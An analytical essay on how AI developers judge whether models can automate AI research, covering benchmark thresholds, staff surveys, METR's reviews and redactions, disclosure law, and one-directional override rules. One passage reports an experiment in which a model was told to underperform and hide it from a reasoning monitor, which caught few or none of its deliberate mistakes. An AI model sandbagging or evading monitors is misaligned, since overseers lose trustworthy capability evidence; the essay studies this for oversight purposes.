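| KernelGen 1P | Write fast, correct kernels for OpenAI's own hardware | Correctness, and speed compared with a baseline |
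| NanoGPT | Train a small language model to a set quality as fast as possible on one chip | Share of the baseline training time saved |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve a small open model within five hours on one chip | Share of the gap closed between the raw model and a reference version trained to follow instructions |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Solve 72 machine-learning competition problems | Rank among strong solutions that OpenAI generated with extra computing power |

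Two of these scores have ceilings that could hide large improvements. On PostTrainBench Lite, a model that matches the reference version gets the full score of 1, and so does a model that far exceeds it. The NanoGPT score is

s = (t₀ − t) / t₀

where t₀ is the baseline training time and t is the model's. The best human solution scores 72.38%, which means that it trains about 3.6 times as fast as the baseline. A solution twice as fast as that one would score 86%, only 14 points more.

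GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol on NanoGPT and did well on kernels. OpenAI cautioned that tuning a small training run doesn't show that a model can design and operate a full-sized one. It discussed the High threshold only for the debugging test, where Astra scored 78.05% (32 of 41 bugs). OpenAI judged this score to be below its "indicative threshold", the level that suggests a model may have the capability, and concluded that Astra had not reached High.

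OpenAI doesn't give a number for the threshold in its discussion of that result. If it was 80%, Astra would have passed it by solving one more bug. The score is also imprecise because the test had only 41 bugs. Treating them as a random sample of similar bugs gives a 95% interval of about 63% to 88%.

It is also unclear how a human engineer would score. Researchers eventually fixed every bug in the set, but different people fixed different bugs, each knowing their own experiment. A capable mid-career engineer who was new to all 41 might solve 38 of them in a few days, or only 25. Astra's score would be some evidence that the model was worse than such an engineer in the first case, and better in the second. OpenAI took more care with this in biology. It had 19 scientists with doctorates answer one set of questions about laboratory protocols, and placed the indicative threshold at the score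 that only the top fifth of them exceeded.

A low score can rule out a capability only if the model was trying. To test whether it could detect deliberate underperformance, OpenAI told Astra to underperform and to hide this from a monitor that read its reasoning. On questions about dangerous knowledge, the monitor caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. On Monorepo-Bench, the task closest to research work, it caught none of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that secretly underperformed. Because Astra was following instructions, the experiment isn't evidence that it held back on the research tests. But OpenAI has to rely on other evidence about the model's behavior to be confident that a score just below a threshold reflects the model's real ability.

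### The Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework assigns the weighing of this evidence to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI staff. The group reviews the test results, can ask for deeper investigation, and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides. The thresholds on individual tests are only indicative, so a score above or below one isn't conclusive.

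The system card for GPT-6 Astra mentions the group in connection with safeguards. An internal report, more detailed than the public one, informed the group's recommendation and the leadership's decision that the protections were sufficient for launch. On self-improvement, OpenAI introduced its result only with the words "we determined". The card doesn't include what the group recommended, whether anyone disagreed or how much the other four tests counted.

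OpenAI's published case for GPT-6 Astra in that assessment consisted of benchmark scores, a kind of evidence that Anthropic had largely stopped relying on in February. OpenAI also cited no staff survey or data on internal use.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists the evaluations it used to assess whether the model reached High separately from "additional informational assessments". This helps readers see which results could have changed the verdict. Anthropic's system cards have seldom separated the two so clearly, and readers have often had to infer which evidence decided the outcome.

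### An automated research intern

OpenAI had plenty of data on internal use. Three days after reporting that GPT-6 Astra was below High, it announced that it had met its goal, set the previous autumn, of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

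The two statements are consistent. An intern is less capable than the highly capable mid-career engineer in the definition of High, especially an intern who is given only well-defined tasks. The goal was also easy to meet as worded, because OpenAI set no required success rate and no limit on how much direction people could give. In the six months before the announcement, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

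Job titles are a poor guide to whether a model meets the High threshold, however, because OpenAI defined the threshold by the model's effect. A hundred interns might help a researcher more than one excellent engineer would. By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and one in ten used more than $7,000. OpenAI's *how agents are transforming work* reports that median use in research was 56 times as high in June 2026 as in November 2025.

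These figures measure how much the agents ran, so an agent that spends eight hours on a failed approach adds as much as one that spends eight hours on a successful one. They also show that use was uneven, with the heaviest tenth of researchers using over ten times as much as the median researcher. High refers to an assistant for every researcher, so a company could have a few dozen people each working with the equivalent of a whole team and still not meet that description.

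Other evidence in the September report comes closer to measuring the agents' actual effect. Attendance dropped at several teams' regular sessions for helping researchers with failing experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal channels for technical help also declined, apparently without moving to another channel staffed by people. Helping colleagues with broken infrastructure is part of a mid-career engineer's job, so these declines are some evidence that agents had taken over part of that job. Experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI noted that its computing power had grown a lot too, which would raise that number even without agents. High-level planning remained a tiny share of what the agents produced.

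OpenAI's staff had made stronger statements before that. The Information reported that Noam Brown, a senior researcher, would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. Brown was making the kind of comparison that the High threshold calls for. OpenAI could ask all its researchers whether they would trade their agents for a capable mid-career engineer working with the tools of 2024. If most of them refused, that would be better evidence that the High threshold had been met than any of the five tests, though it would have the weaknesses of any staff survey.

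### Forty-six per cent of half-day tasks

OpenAI published a second *Research acceleration* report, subtitled "The jagged frontier" (2026), the day after it released GPT-6.2 Astra. The report estimates that in October agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The median researcher now used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, about four times the August figure. Over 250 working days that comes to $600,000 a year, as much as a well-paid engineer might cost, although OpenAI pays less than list price to run its models.

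An agent that succeeds at 46% of such tasks could still qualify as High, though an engineer with the same record would not be called highly capable, because a researcher can run many agents and discard the failures. Suppose a good human assistant finishes two or three such tasks in a day. A researcher who gives six of them to agents can expect about three successes (6 × 0.46 ≈ 2.8) and three failures. If each result takes ten minutes to check, she matches the assistant's output for an hour of her own time. If each takes an hour, checking fills most of her day and she would be better off with the assistant.

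So the same success rate is consistent with a model above High and with one well below it, depending on how much effort it takes to tell good work from bad. OpenAI's figures by type of task give evidence both for and against High. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users, and a mid-career engineer would be expected to do both. The agents can already serve as an assistant to a team that needs its training runs watched overnight, but not to one that builds serving software.

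The rise from 23% to 46% is also hard to interpret because researchers choose which tasks to hand over, and they tend to try harder ones as agents improve. Two tasks that would each take a person three hours can also differ greatly in how clearly they are specified. The true improvement was larger than a doubling if researchers were giving agents vaguer requests in October than in March, and smaller if they had learned which tasks to avoid. In the September report, an AI classifier decided whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out the cases with an uncertain outcome, which may well be the ones where an agent produced something plausible that nobody had checked.

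In September, OpenAI did not try to convert such numbers into a pace of progress. It expected overall progress to grow more slowly than its measures of activity, because the work that agents can't do becomes the bottleneck. That caution is sound, and it poses no problem for the High threshold, which concerns help to researchers rather than how fast models improve. The pace matters for OpenAI's Critical threshold, but the figures on half-day tasks are far from enough to show whether a model has reached it.

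### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind uses test scores to decide which models need further assessment by its experts. Its Frontier Safety Framework pairs each dangerous capability level with early-warning tests, and each test with an alert threshold. The company aims to set the threshold low enough that a model reaches it before it has the dangerous capability. A model that stays below the threshold needs no further assessment for that capability. If a model reaches it, the company's experts consider further tests and how the model would perform in a realistic case, then judge whether it has reached the capability level.

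The main test for AI research has been RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning engineering tasks that METR built. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting code, and 1 means matching an expert's reference solution. Google DeepMind's February 2026 model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro reports an average of 1.27, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro three months earlier. On one task, the newer model cut the running time of a fine-tuning script from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the reference solution.

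The company still placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below the alert threshold for AI research. The card doesn't state the threshold, but it must have been above 1.27, so a model could do clearly better than the experts' solutions without triggering the alert. A threshold that high is defensible for the automation level in Google DeepMind's framework, because replacing an entire team takes far more than completing RE-Bench's short, automatically scored tasks. The threshold is harder to defend for the framework's other level, a substantial acceleration of AI progress. Faster engineering might contribute to that acceleration long before a model could replace anyone, so an alert designed to precede it should probably trigger earlier.

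Neither Gemini model reached the alert threshold for AI research, so Google DeepMind didn't have to show how its experts would judge a close case there. It has done so for cyberattacks, where Gemini 3 Pro reached the alert threshold but the company concluded after further assessment that the model had not reached the capability level. An alert therefore works much like Anthropic's "cannot rule out", in that test results alone no longer settle the question and people have to decide. Google DeepMind's version has the advantage of reporting the alert as well as the verdict, so readers can tell whether a "not reached" was clear from the tests or needed further argument.

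### The three companies compared

The table compares how the two companies supported their verdicts on whether AI can automate AI research. The OpenAI entries cover GPT-6 Astra, and the Google DeepMind entries cover Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bars set in advance | Numerical bars on research tasks until February 2026; since then, a factor of 2 in the pace of progress | An indicative threshold on the debugging test, with no number in the discussion | An alert threshold on RE-Bench, with no number in the model card |
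| Published staff surveys | Yes, of 4 to 18 people, from May 2025 to April 2026 | None in the assessment | None in the model card |
| Stated uncertainty | Explicit, and growing from November 2025 | General warning that scores are a lower bound on ability; verdict itself unqualified | Verdict unqualified |
| Outside review of the AI research verdict | METR reviewed two risk reports and separately assessed the pace of progress | None reported; outside groups tested biology, cybersecurity and how well monitors can follow the model's reasoning | None reported; the company ran METR's test itself |

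Anthropic's evidence looks the weakest largely because Anthropic published so much of it. METR could criticise the answer scale in Anthropic's survey because Anthropic had run one and shared the questions. Nobody can criticise the Safety Advisory Group's reasoning about GPT-6 Astra in the same way, but that is no reason to think the reasoning was better.

None of the three companies does well now on bars set in advance. Anthropic has dropped its task bars. The other two still have theirs, but readers who don't know where a bar is set can't check whether it moved between models. OpenAI's biology section shows that a company can publish such numbers. It lists each test's indicative threshold alongside the model's score and, for several tests, how human experts did.

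OpenAI has come closer than the others to publishing a record of how often its agents succeed at the work its researchers give them. Its two reports on research give success rates by length and type of task, including low ones, and figures on how often people had to step in. Anthropic has published the share of research that Claude leads and some examples of failure, but no comparable record. However, OpenAI published its figures separately from its determinations. The GPT-6 Astra system card gave scores on five tests, and the September report described what agents were doing in the company's offices, but OpenAI did not explain how the report's findings bore on the test scores.

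An unqualified verdict also doesn't show how close a model is to the threshold. OpenAI wrote on September 3 that GPT-6 Astra "does not reach our High threshold", and 75 days later it released a successor that did. The first verdict may have been right, since a model can improve a lot in that time. But Astra had solved 32 of 41 bugs on the test that OpenAI considered an early sign of research ability, and OpenAI's researchers were already handing agents more hours of work than they did themselves. Anthropic gave its readers some warning of what was coming when it said in February that it was uncertain about Opus 4.6, while OpenAI's readers had to find that warning in the scores.

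## What outsiders could check

Anthropic's public risk report from August 2026 stated that the acceleration was below a factor of 2. It left out the more specific estimate in the private version, which METR read, that the factor was just below 2 and possibly above.

Anthropic's employees could use unreleased models that METR never tried. This let them closely observe their own work, but not the company's overall pace. Their estimate of a twelvefold speedup came from informal Slack polls answered with emoji reactions, and Brinsa reports that METR treated it as very loose evidence.

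### The two versions of the August report

The public wording, "not yet by a factor of 2", was true, but it was as consistent with a speedup of 1.3 as with the 1.97 that METR calculated from one of the private indicators. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt, whose formula Kwa used, had expected AI to speed up research by 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Only the private version would have given Greenblatt a reason to raise that estimate. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration.

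Secrecy doesn't explain the difference well. Competitors can learn from a ratio how fast Anthropic is moving but not how to catch up, and Anthropic let METR publish the 1.97 in November. The figure may have been more sensitive in August, when a rival could have used it to guess how soon stronger models would arrive. But Anthropic could have told readers that it might already be past a factor of 2 without giving the figure.

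Readers waited 12 weeks for METR's account of the private version. If Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the old pace, it made as much progress in those weeks as it used to make in nearly six months. Brinsa argues that oversight has to happen after a company makes an advance internally and before the company discloses it.

The February report had a similar delay. METR began its official review on March 6, sent Anthropic a draft list of disagreements on March 25 and shared both versions of the review on April 27. By then Anthropic had assessed Mythos Preview, a stronger model that the review didn't cover.

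### From a right of veto to redactions

METR had reviewed Anthropic's risk reports before. In its first review, METR (2025) read both redacted and unredacted drafts and commented on what Anthropic had chosen to remove. METR did the same for Opus 4.6 in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), after Anthropic had cut five passages from the public version.

The February report on automated research had no marked redactions for METR to judge. But Anthropic kept much of the evidence private by omitting it from the report, including the research test suites and the results of monitoring for acceleration. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to omit this material.

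The terms of METR's reviews changed during 2026:

| Subject of METR's review | What METR could see | Anthropic's rights over publication | How Anthropic used them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated research, February report | A private supplement, the survey questions and an internal review of the report | Redaction and a general veto | No redactions, no veto |
| Misalignment, August report | The internal version of the risk report only | Redaction and a veto | No redactions, no veto; METR made minor changes after feedback |
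| Automated research, August report | The private version and extensive internal data | Redaction of non-public information | METR described every redaction important to its conclusions |
| Pace of progress, October | Internal data and interviews | Redaction of non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

A company's right to veto a review matters even when the company doesn't use it, because readers can't know about reviews that were stopped. METR had some protection in the February round because it could say publicly throughout that it was reviewing the report, so people would have asked why if no review had appeared. METR described the process as a pilot and wanted to limit Anthropic's future control to redactions.

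Anthropic still had a veto over the review of the misalignment section in its August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work relatively lightweight and say they expect different terms in future. By then, Anthropic had announced a new arrangement for METR's staff. Under it, Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analyses, according to the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

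METR gained stronger rights over the year, but readers could check less of its main conclusion in November than in May. The May review quoted the survey's wording, so anyone could judge METR's criticism of it. In November, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But METR noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

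Part of the doubled-progress criterion concerns acceleration beyond a doubling. METR reported no bottleneck or strongly diminishing return that would prevent this, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Outsiders can check the published benchmark analysis for signs of a doubling, but they have to trust METR on much of the evidence about further acceleration.

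### Criticism and credit

When Anthropic released Opus 4.6, Mowshowitz complained that the model was passing the tests meant to rule out dangerous abilities, and that the company had responded by surveying staff and letting its leaders decide on "vibes". He asked how many yes answers would have changed the decision. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns of catastrophic risk from AI, thought Anthropic's original commitments would probably have required it to pause development. By February 2026, Anthropic's policy required much less, so Barnett's complaint is as much about the loosened commitments as about the survey.

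Mowshowitz still thought releasing Opus 4.6 with its existing safeguards was correct. He objected to the process because he didn't expect it to keep leading to the right decision for stronger models. He didn't consider Anthropic unusually bad. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, saw almost no pressure on Anthropic or its competitors to do things differently.

In November Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing METR's investigation. He would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them if they were necessary to get the report. METR called its access to internal data on AI research "unprecedented". The data included training metrics, the computing power used in each area and forecasts for a future model. None of Anthropic's rivals has published an outside assessment of its research pace based on comparable access.

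Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have allowed some outside scrutiny. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to non-public information, some of it about the pace of progress. The report assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents inside the companies and did not test any company's judgment of what its models can do.

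### Is confidentiality a good enough reason?

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a better reason than ordinary commercial secrecy. If Anthropic published how it divides computing power between kinds of training, competitors could skip some experiments and AI progress might speed up further, so a company worried about acceleration should keep such details private.

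Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic repeated this in White (2026), *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, a December 4 letter from its head of UK and Ireland to a House of Commons committee that had asked about the redactions. White called the redactions a trade-off that the company continues to assess, and declined to give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information.

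The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day in a letter with the same title. He accepted that Anthropic might have good reasons not to publish the material but argued that it could still show the committee a confidential copy. He asked for one by December 11.

Byrne is right that the risk of helping competitors is a better reason to withhold the evidence from the public than to withhold it from everyone. Anthropic had already shown it to METR's staff. Each additional reader makes a leak more likely, and members of Parliament would need technical advisers to judge training data. Having a few cleared experts read the evidence for the committee might therefore be safer than sending a full copy. Mowshowitz endorses a more forceful option, the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic.

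### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents embedded evaluators as an alternative to publishing everything. Six METR staff received company hardware, desks and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment team. Anthropic wants evaluators to have no equity in the company they assess, and METR will publish the results of its assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

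Inside access lets evaluators find problems that a company's public account leaves out, as METR did with the August estimate. But evaluators depend on the company for that access. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment for its autumn assessment, though it used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data. Brinsa writes that the access exceeded METR's expectations, but that Anthropic could decline individual requests. A company that disliked one evaluator's conclusions could invite a more lenient one next time. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could help by commissioning reviews itself. It had the power to request an external review of the August report but hadn't done so when thezvi wrote about it.

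Three weeks before Anthropic's announcement, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. If they publish only a verdict, nobody can tell a careful investigation from a friendly one. Scientists outside the companies also need the evidence to form their own views, and other developers need enough detail to try a safety method themselves.

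METR came closer to this standard in August 2026, when it investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR didn't share its prompts or code, but Cotra thinks someone who reads that report carefully can interpret it about as well as she can. The November assessment fell well short of this, and METR itself said readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

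Cotra wants to help other developers learn and Anthropic doesn't want to help them, but these aims mostly concern different information. A rival can learn how Anthropic monitors its models without learning how it trains them. The aims are harder to reconcile in a determination about the pace of research, because some of the best evidence is about training methods. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. An outsider can repeat an analysis of published scores but not an interview inside Anthropic.

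Regularly published figures are useful for that reason. Benjamin Todd, for example, extrapolated Anthropic's figures on automation and estimated that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027. Anyone can redo that extrapolation and compare it with what happens, but nobody outside Anthropic can recheck how Claude rated the underlying tasks. In May, METR suggested tracking algorithmic efficiency and spending on the inputs to AI research. Those measures would come closer to the rate of progress in the threshold, but they would also be more useful to competitors.

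### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators. They may redact trade secrets, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can and keep the unredacted text for five years. Developers send summaries of the risks from models they use internally to a state office, not to the public. The law also protects staff who work on these risks and report a serious danger.

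The act defines catastrophic risk by events such as mass deaths or very large financial losses, and its list of causes does not include automated AI research. A developer could therefore argue that these duties don't cover a determination about whether progress has doubled, at least until the developer links the acceleration to one of the listed causes.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities developers should consider when identifying risks. Signatories send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each covered model, explaining why they consider its risks acceptable. They have to publish only a summary, and only if this is needed to assess or reduce the risks. The regulator may therefore see much more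 of the reasoning than the public. Neither the code nor the Act requires a developer to publish the estimate that decided a close case.

### Disclosures that would not give away research methods

A developer could let outsiders test a determination by publishing:

- **The estimate, its range and its baseline**, even when the estimate falls just short of the threshold.
- **The full survey form**, with how the company chose respondents and their answers before and after any follow-up.
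- **Every test it has dropped since the last determination**, with the reason and the latest model's score.
- **The main objections from internal reviewers**, and how the people who made the decision answered them. Anthropic's August report already includes Claude's review of the risk assessment for misalignment.
- **The direction of redacted evidence.** An outside reviewer could state whether each important redaction made the threshold seem closer or further away, unless that would itself reveal a method.
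- **Old forecasts.** The company could give an outside reviewer its forecasts for the next model and publish them six months after that model's release, when they would be less useful to competitors. Readers could then check whether its forecasts tend to be too high or too low, which matters for a determination like the one in November that rests on future models.

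## Rules that let judgment only raise a determination

Disclosure lets outsiders criticise a determination after a company has made it. A company could also limit its own discretion beforehand by adopting a one-directional override. Under this rule, experts may declare a threshold reached when the test scores are below the bar, but they may not declare it unreached when the scores are at or above the bar. Let T be 1 if the scores reach the bar and J be 1 if the experts judge that the model has crossed, with both 0 otherwise. The determination is then

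D = max(T, J)

where 1 means "reached". A company that lets experts overrule the scores in both directions uses D = J, so its scores matter only if they change the experts' minds. A company that consults experts only about models that reach the bar uses D = min(T, J), which lets judgment lower the result but never raise it. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds work roughly like this, since its experts assess only the models that reach them.

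The argument for letting judgment only raise a determination is mostly about incentives. People at a company that wants to release a model can nearly always find a reason why a high score doesn't count, and sometimes the reason is correct. They usually gain less from arguing that a model is more dangerous than its scores indicate, so that argument deserves more trust.

The rule also has to specify whose judgment counts. Suppose a single yes from any of 16 employees were enough to raise the determination, and each had an independent 15% chance of wrongly answering yes. The chance of at least one false alarm would be about 93% (1 − 0.85^16). Requiring a majority of a panel, or a share of votes fixed in advance, would work better.

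### Partial versions at Anthropic

Anthropic has never adopted the full rule, but parts of its process could only raise a determination. When it tested Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic found that some snapshots did better on weapons-related tests and others on cybersecurity or autonomy. It compiled all their scores for the people making the determination, so a weak snapshot couldn't cancel out a strong one. Counting every snapshot also raises the chance that one reaches a bar by luck. If each of five snapshots had an independent 10% chance of doing so, at least one would reach it 41% of the time. The real increase is smaller because snapshots of one model share most of their training.

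Anthropic's decision about Opus 4 and weapons came closer to a rule about judgment. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* at the time allowed a model to stay under the lower safety standard only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Opus 4 did better than earlier models at tasks related to acquiring viruses, and several outside testers found it qualitatively different from anything they had tested before. Anthropic couldn't rule out that the model had crossed a threshold, so it applied the stricter safeguards as a "precautionary, provisional action". Claude Sonnet 4, released at the same time, had improved less and stayed under the lower standard.

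This approach strengthened the safeguards but left the determination open, which seems better than forcing a company to say a model has crossed a threshold when the company doesn't believe it has. The one-directional rule can work the same way if "reached" means "treat as reached until further evidence". The safeguards may also be useful even if the model hasn't reached the threshold. When Anthropic reran biology-related prompts on Opus 4, the stricter safeguards blocked every harmful response.

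For automated AI research, Anthropic instead tried to make the determination matter less by promising sabotage risk reports for all later models that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5. It said it did not expect its tests for the entry-level researcher threshold to be "load-bearing" in future. Somebody still has to judge whether a new model "clearly exceeds" Opus 4.5, but that is much easier than judging whether the new model can replace a researcher.

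The promise didn't cover Opus 4.5, whose scores had already roughly reached the bars. Anthropic had carried out only a preliminary alignment audit of that model, though it strongly believed it could make at least as good a safety argument as it had for Opus 4. A one-directional rule would have required Anthropic to write that argument down. Since the model already had the required security, a false alarm would have meant little more work than writing a report.

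Opus 4.6's scores again roughly reached the benchmark cutoffs, but Anthropic used judgment to conclude that the model had not crossed the capability threshold. The company prepared the sabotage report it had promised and planned to publish it shortly after the launch. This was the main precaution that a one-directional rule would have triggered, but the public could read the argument only once the model was in use.

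"Roughly reached" would not be precise enough for such a rule. Opus 4.6 narrowly passed the bar for Anthropic's second suite but missed two of the bars in the first. It would have reached the threshold under a rule based on the second suite, but not under one that required every bar. The company has to choose between these rules before it sees the results.

### What the rule gains and what it costs

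Suppose a test catches 70% of true crossings and raises a false alarm for 10% of models that haven't crossed. Expert judgment catches 60% and raises a false alarm for 15%. If their errors are independent, both miss a crossing 12% of the time (0.3 × 0.4), so a rule that accepts either alarm catches 88%. The same rule raises a false alarm for 23.5% of models that haven't crossed (1 − 0.9 × 0.85).

The table applies these rates to 100 models, 20 of which have crossed.

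| Rule | Crossings caught, of 20 | False alarms, of 80 | Chance that a model declared "not reached" has crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test alone | 14 | 8 | 7.7% |
| Experts decide in both directions | 12 | 12 | 10.5% |
| Experts can only raise | 17.6 | 18.8 | 3.8% |
| Experts can only lower | 8.4 | 1.2 | 12.8% |

Compared with the test alone, letting experts raise the result catches 3.6 more crossings and adds 10.8 false alarms, or three for each extra crossing. The rule therefore pays when a miss costs more than three times as much as a false alarm. In general, the break-even ratio is

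c = Δf(1 − π) / (Δs × π)

where Δs is the increase in the share of crossings caught, Δf is the increase in the false alarm rate and π is the share of models that have crossed. The result depends heavily on π. If only 5% of models had crossed, the ratio would be about 14.

Letting experts only lower the result makes false alarms very rare, but it also makes a "not reached" verdict the least reassuring of the four rules. Lowering the test's threshold can help only so much, because even if the test caught every crossing, the combined rule would still catch only the 60% that the experts catch.

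If the model in this example passes the test but the experts judge that it hasn't crossed the threshold, there is still a 45% chance that it has, which is too high to rule out. The chance would be much lower with a saturated test, which probably better describes the tests Opus 4.6 took. If 95% of models that have crossed the threshold pass and 90% of those that haven't also pass, the chance falls to 11%.

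### When tests and experts make the same mistakes

Experts add less if they miss the same threshold crossings as the test. This could easily happen at an AI company, where staff and testers may use the same weak scaffold. A model that deliberately underperformed could also mislead both groups. Experts who have already seen a low score may interpret their own experience in light of it.

Shared false alarms have the opposite effect. If the test and the experts raise false alarms about the same models, the combined rule adds fewer false alarms than their separate rates suggest. The next table keeps the rates above and a 20% share of crossings, but gives some of the errors a correlation of 0.4.

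| Errors in common | Crossings caught | False alarms | Rule pays if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 23.5% | 3 false alarms |
| False alarms only | 88% | 19% | 2 |
| Misses and false alarms | 79% | 19% | 4 |
| Misses only | 79% | 23.5% | 6 |
| Experts catch only what the test catches | 70% | 23.5% | Never pays |

An expert who mainly rereads benchmark results adds false alarms but catches little that the tests missed. A company can reduce this overlap between judgment and scores by asking experts for a written judgment before they see any scores, and having them try the model on long, loosely defined projects that the tests leave out.

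### Evidence from probation and banking

Other fields have used overrides often enough to check them against outcomes. US federal probation officers score each person on 15 factors, and the total determines which of four risk levels applies. Officers may change the level if a supervisor approves. *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) covers 259,571 people under supervision. Officers changed the level for 10.6% of them, nearly always to a higher one.

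The changes made predictions worse. The paper measures accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that someone who was later rearrested had a higher risk level than someone who wasn't, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Among the people whose level changed, the AUC fell from 0.67 to 0.56. Much of that fall came from a policy that let officers raise people's levels because they had been convicted of a sex offence. It put 93% of those affected in the top level, so the levels hardly distinguished between them. Where officers used their own discretion, which is closer to an expert's judgment of a model, the AUC fell less, from 0.67 to 0.63.

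A lower AUC doesn't settle whether raising the levels was worthwhile, since someone who fears misses far more than false alarms might accept it. The paper's counts allow a more direct comparison if the top two levels are treated as an alarm. Officers' discretionary changes to 13,228 people's levels caught about 1,010 more of those whom police later rearrested and added about 4,930 false alarms, or 4.9 for each extra catch. Leaving the scores alone and starting the alarm one level lower would have caught nearly as many extra people, about 910, with 3.9 false alarms for each.

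One reason may be that officers counted the same facts twice. Their most common justification for a discretionary change was substance abuse, which the score already includes. An earlier study of 58,524 assessments, which Cohen and colleagues review, found that people whose level was changed reoffended at about the same rate as others at their original level.

Closer supervision might have prevented some crimes, which would make the officers' judgment look worse than it was. Cohen and colleagues reject this explanation because the overall rearrest rate is 15% under both the original and the changed levels. But both figures describe the same people after the same supervision, so they would match even if the explanation were correct. A similar problem would arise with AI, because safeguards that prevent harm can make a correct warning look mistaken.

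Overrides rarely help in the broader evidence either. *A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025) covers 21 studies of eight risk tools. In studies that separately analysed the people whose ratings were overridden, the average AUC fell from 0.674 to 0.593. Accuracy can fall even when most overrides lower the risk level, as in one Canadian study in Cohen and colleagues' review, where assessors lowered it in 144 of 237 overrides.

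The banking evidence is less favourable to a one-directional rule. *Can market information outperform hard and soft information in predicting corporate defaults?* (Filomeni, Bose and colleagues) examined one bank's ratings of 437 mid-sized European firms. In the final step, loan officers moved 14% of the ratings toward lower risk and 6% toward higher risk. The changes toward lower risk helped predict which firms would avoid default, while those toward higher risk had no statistically significant effect. A rule that let officers only raise the risk would have excluded the more useful changes. However, officers raised the risk for only about 24 firms, too few to show that those changes were worthless.

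Officers at the bank had to explain each of these overrides in writing to reviewers at headquarters, and a weak explanation could damage their careers. AI companies often lack this safeguard. Officers could also adjust ratings through an earlier questionnaire, but nobody reviewed those answers, and Filomeni and colleagues think officers tended to use it to inflate the ratings of fairly risky borrowers. Independent review may therefore provide some of the protection that a one-directional rule is meant to provide.

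Incentives are still a good reason to distrust judgments that suit the person making them. *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020) examined nearly 250,000 loan applications and found that officers whose pay depended on loan volume manipulated ratings significantly, even those based only on hard data. Sincere experts can also err. *Credit Ratings and Bank Monitoring Ability* (2013), a study of two large Swedish banks, found results consistent with loan officers giving too much weight to their private information.

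None of this shows that using judgment to raise a determination makes it more accurate. The case for the rule in AI is that misses do more harm than false alarms and that tests are less reliable than a probation score. Researchers can check a probation score against thousands of outcomes, but nobody has a record of models that turned out to have crossed an AI research threshold. Experts may have more to add where the score is poorly calibrated.

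### Objections and possible repairs

Saturation is the most serious problem. With the nearly saturated test described above, a one-directional rule would raise a false alarm for 91.5% of the models that haven't crossed the threshold. Nearly every new model would trigger the alarm, and staff would soon stop taking it seriously. The company could drop the test, but dropping it because a model passed would have the same effect as a downward override.

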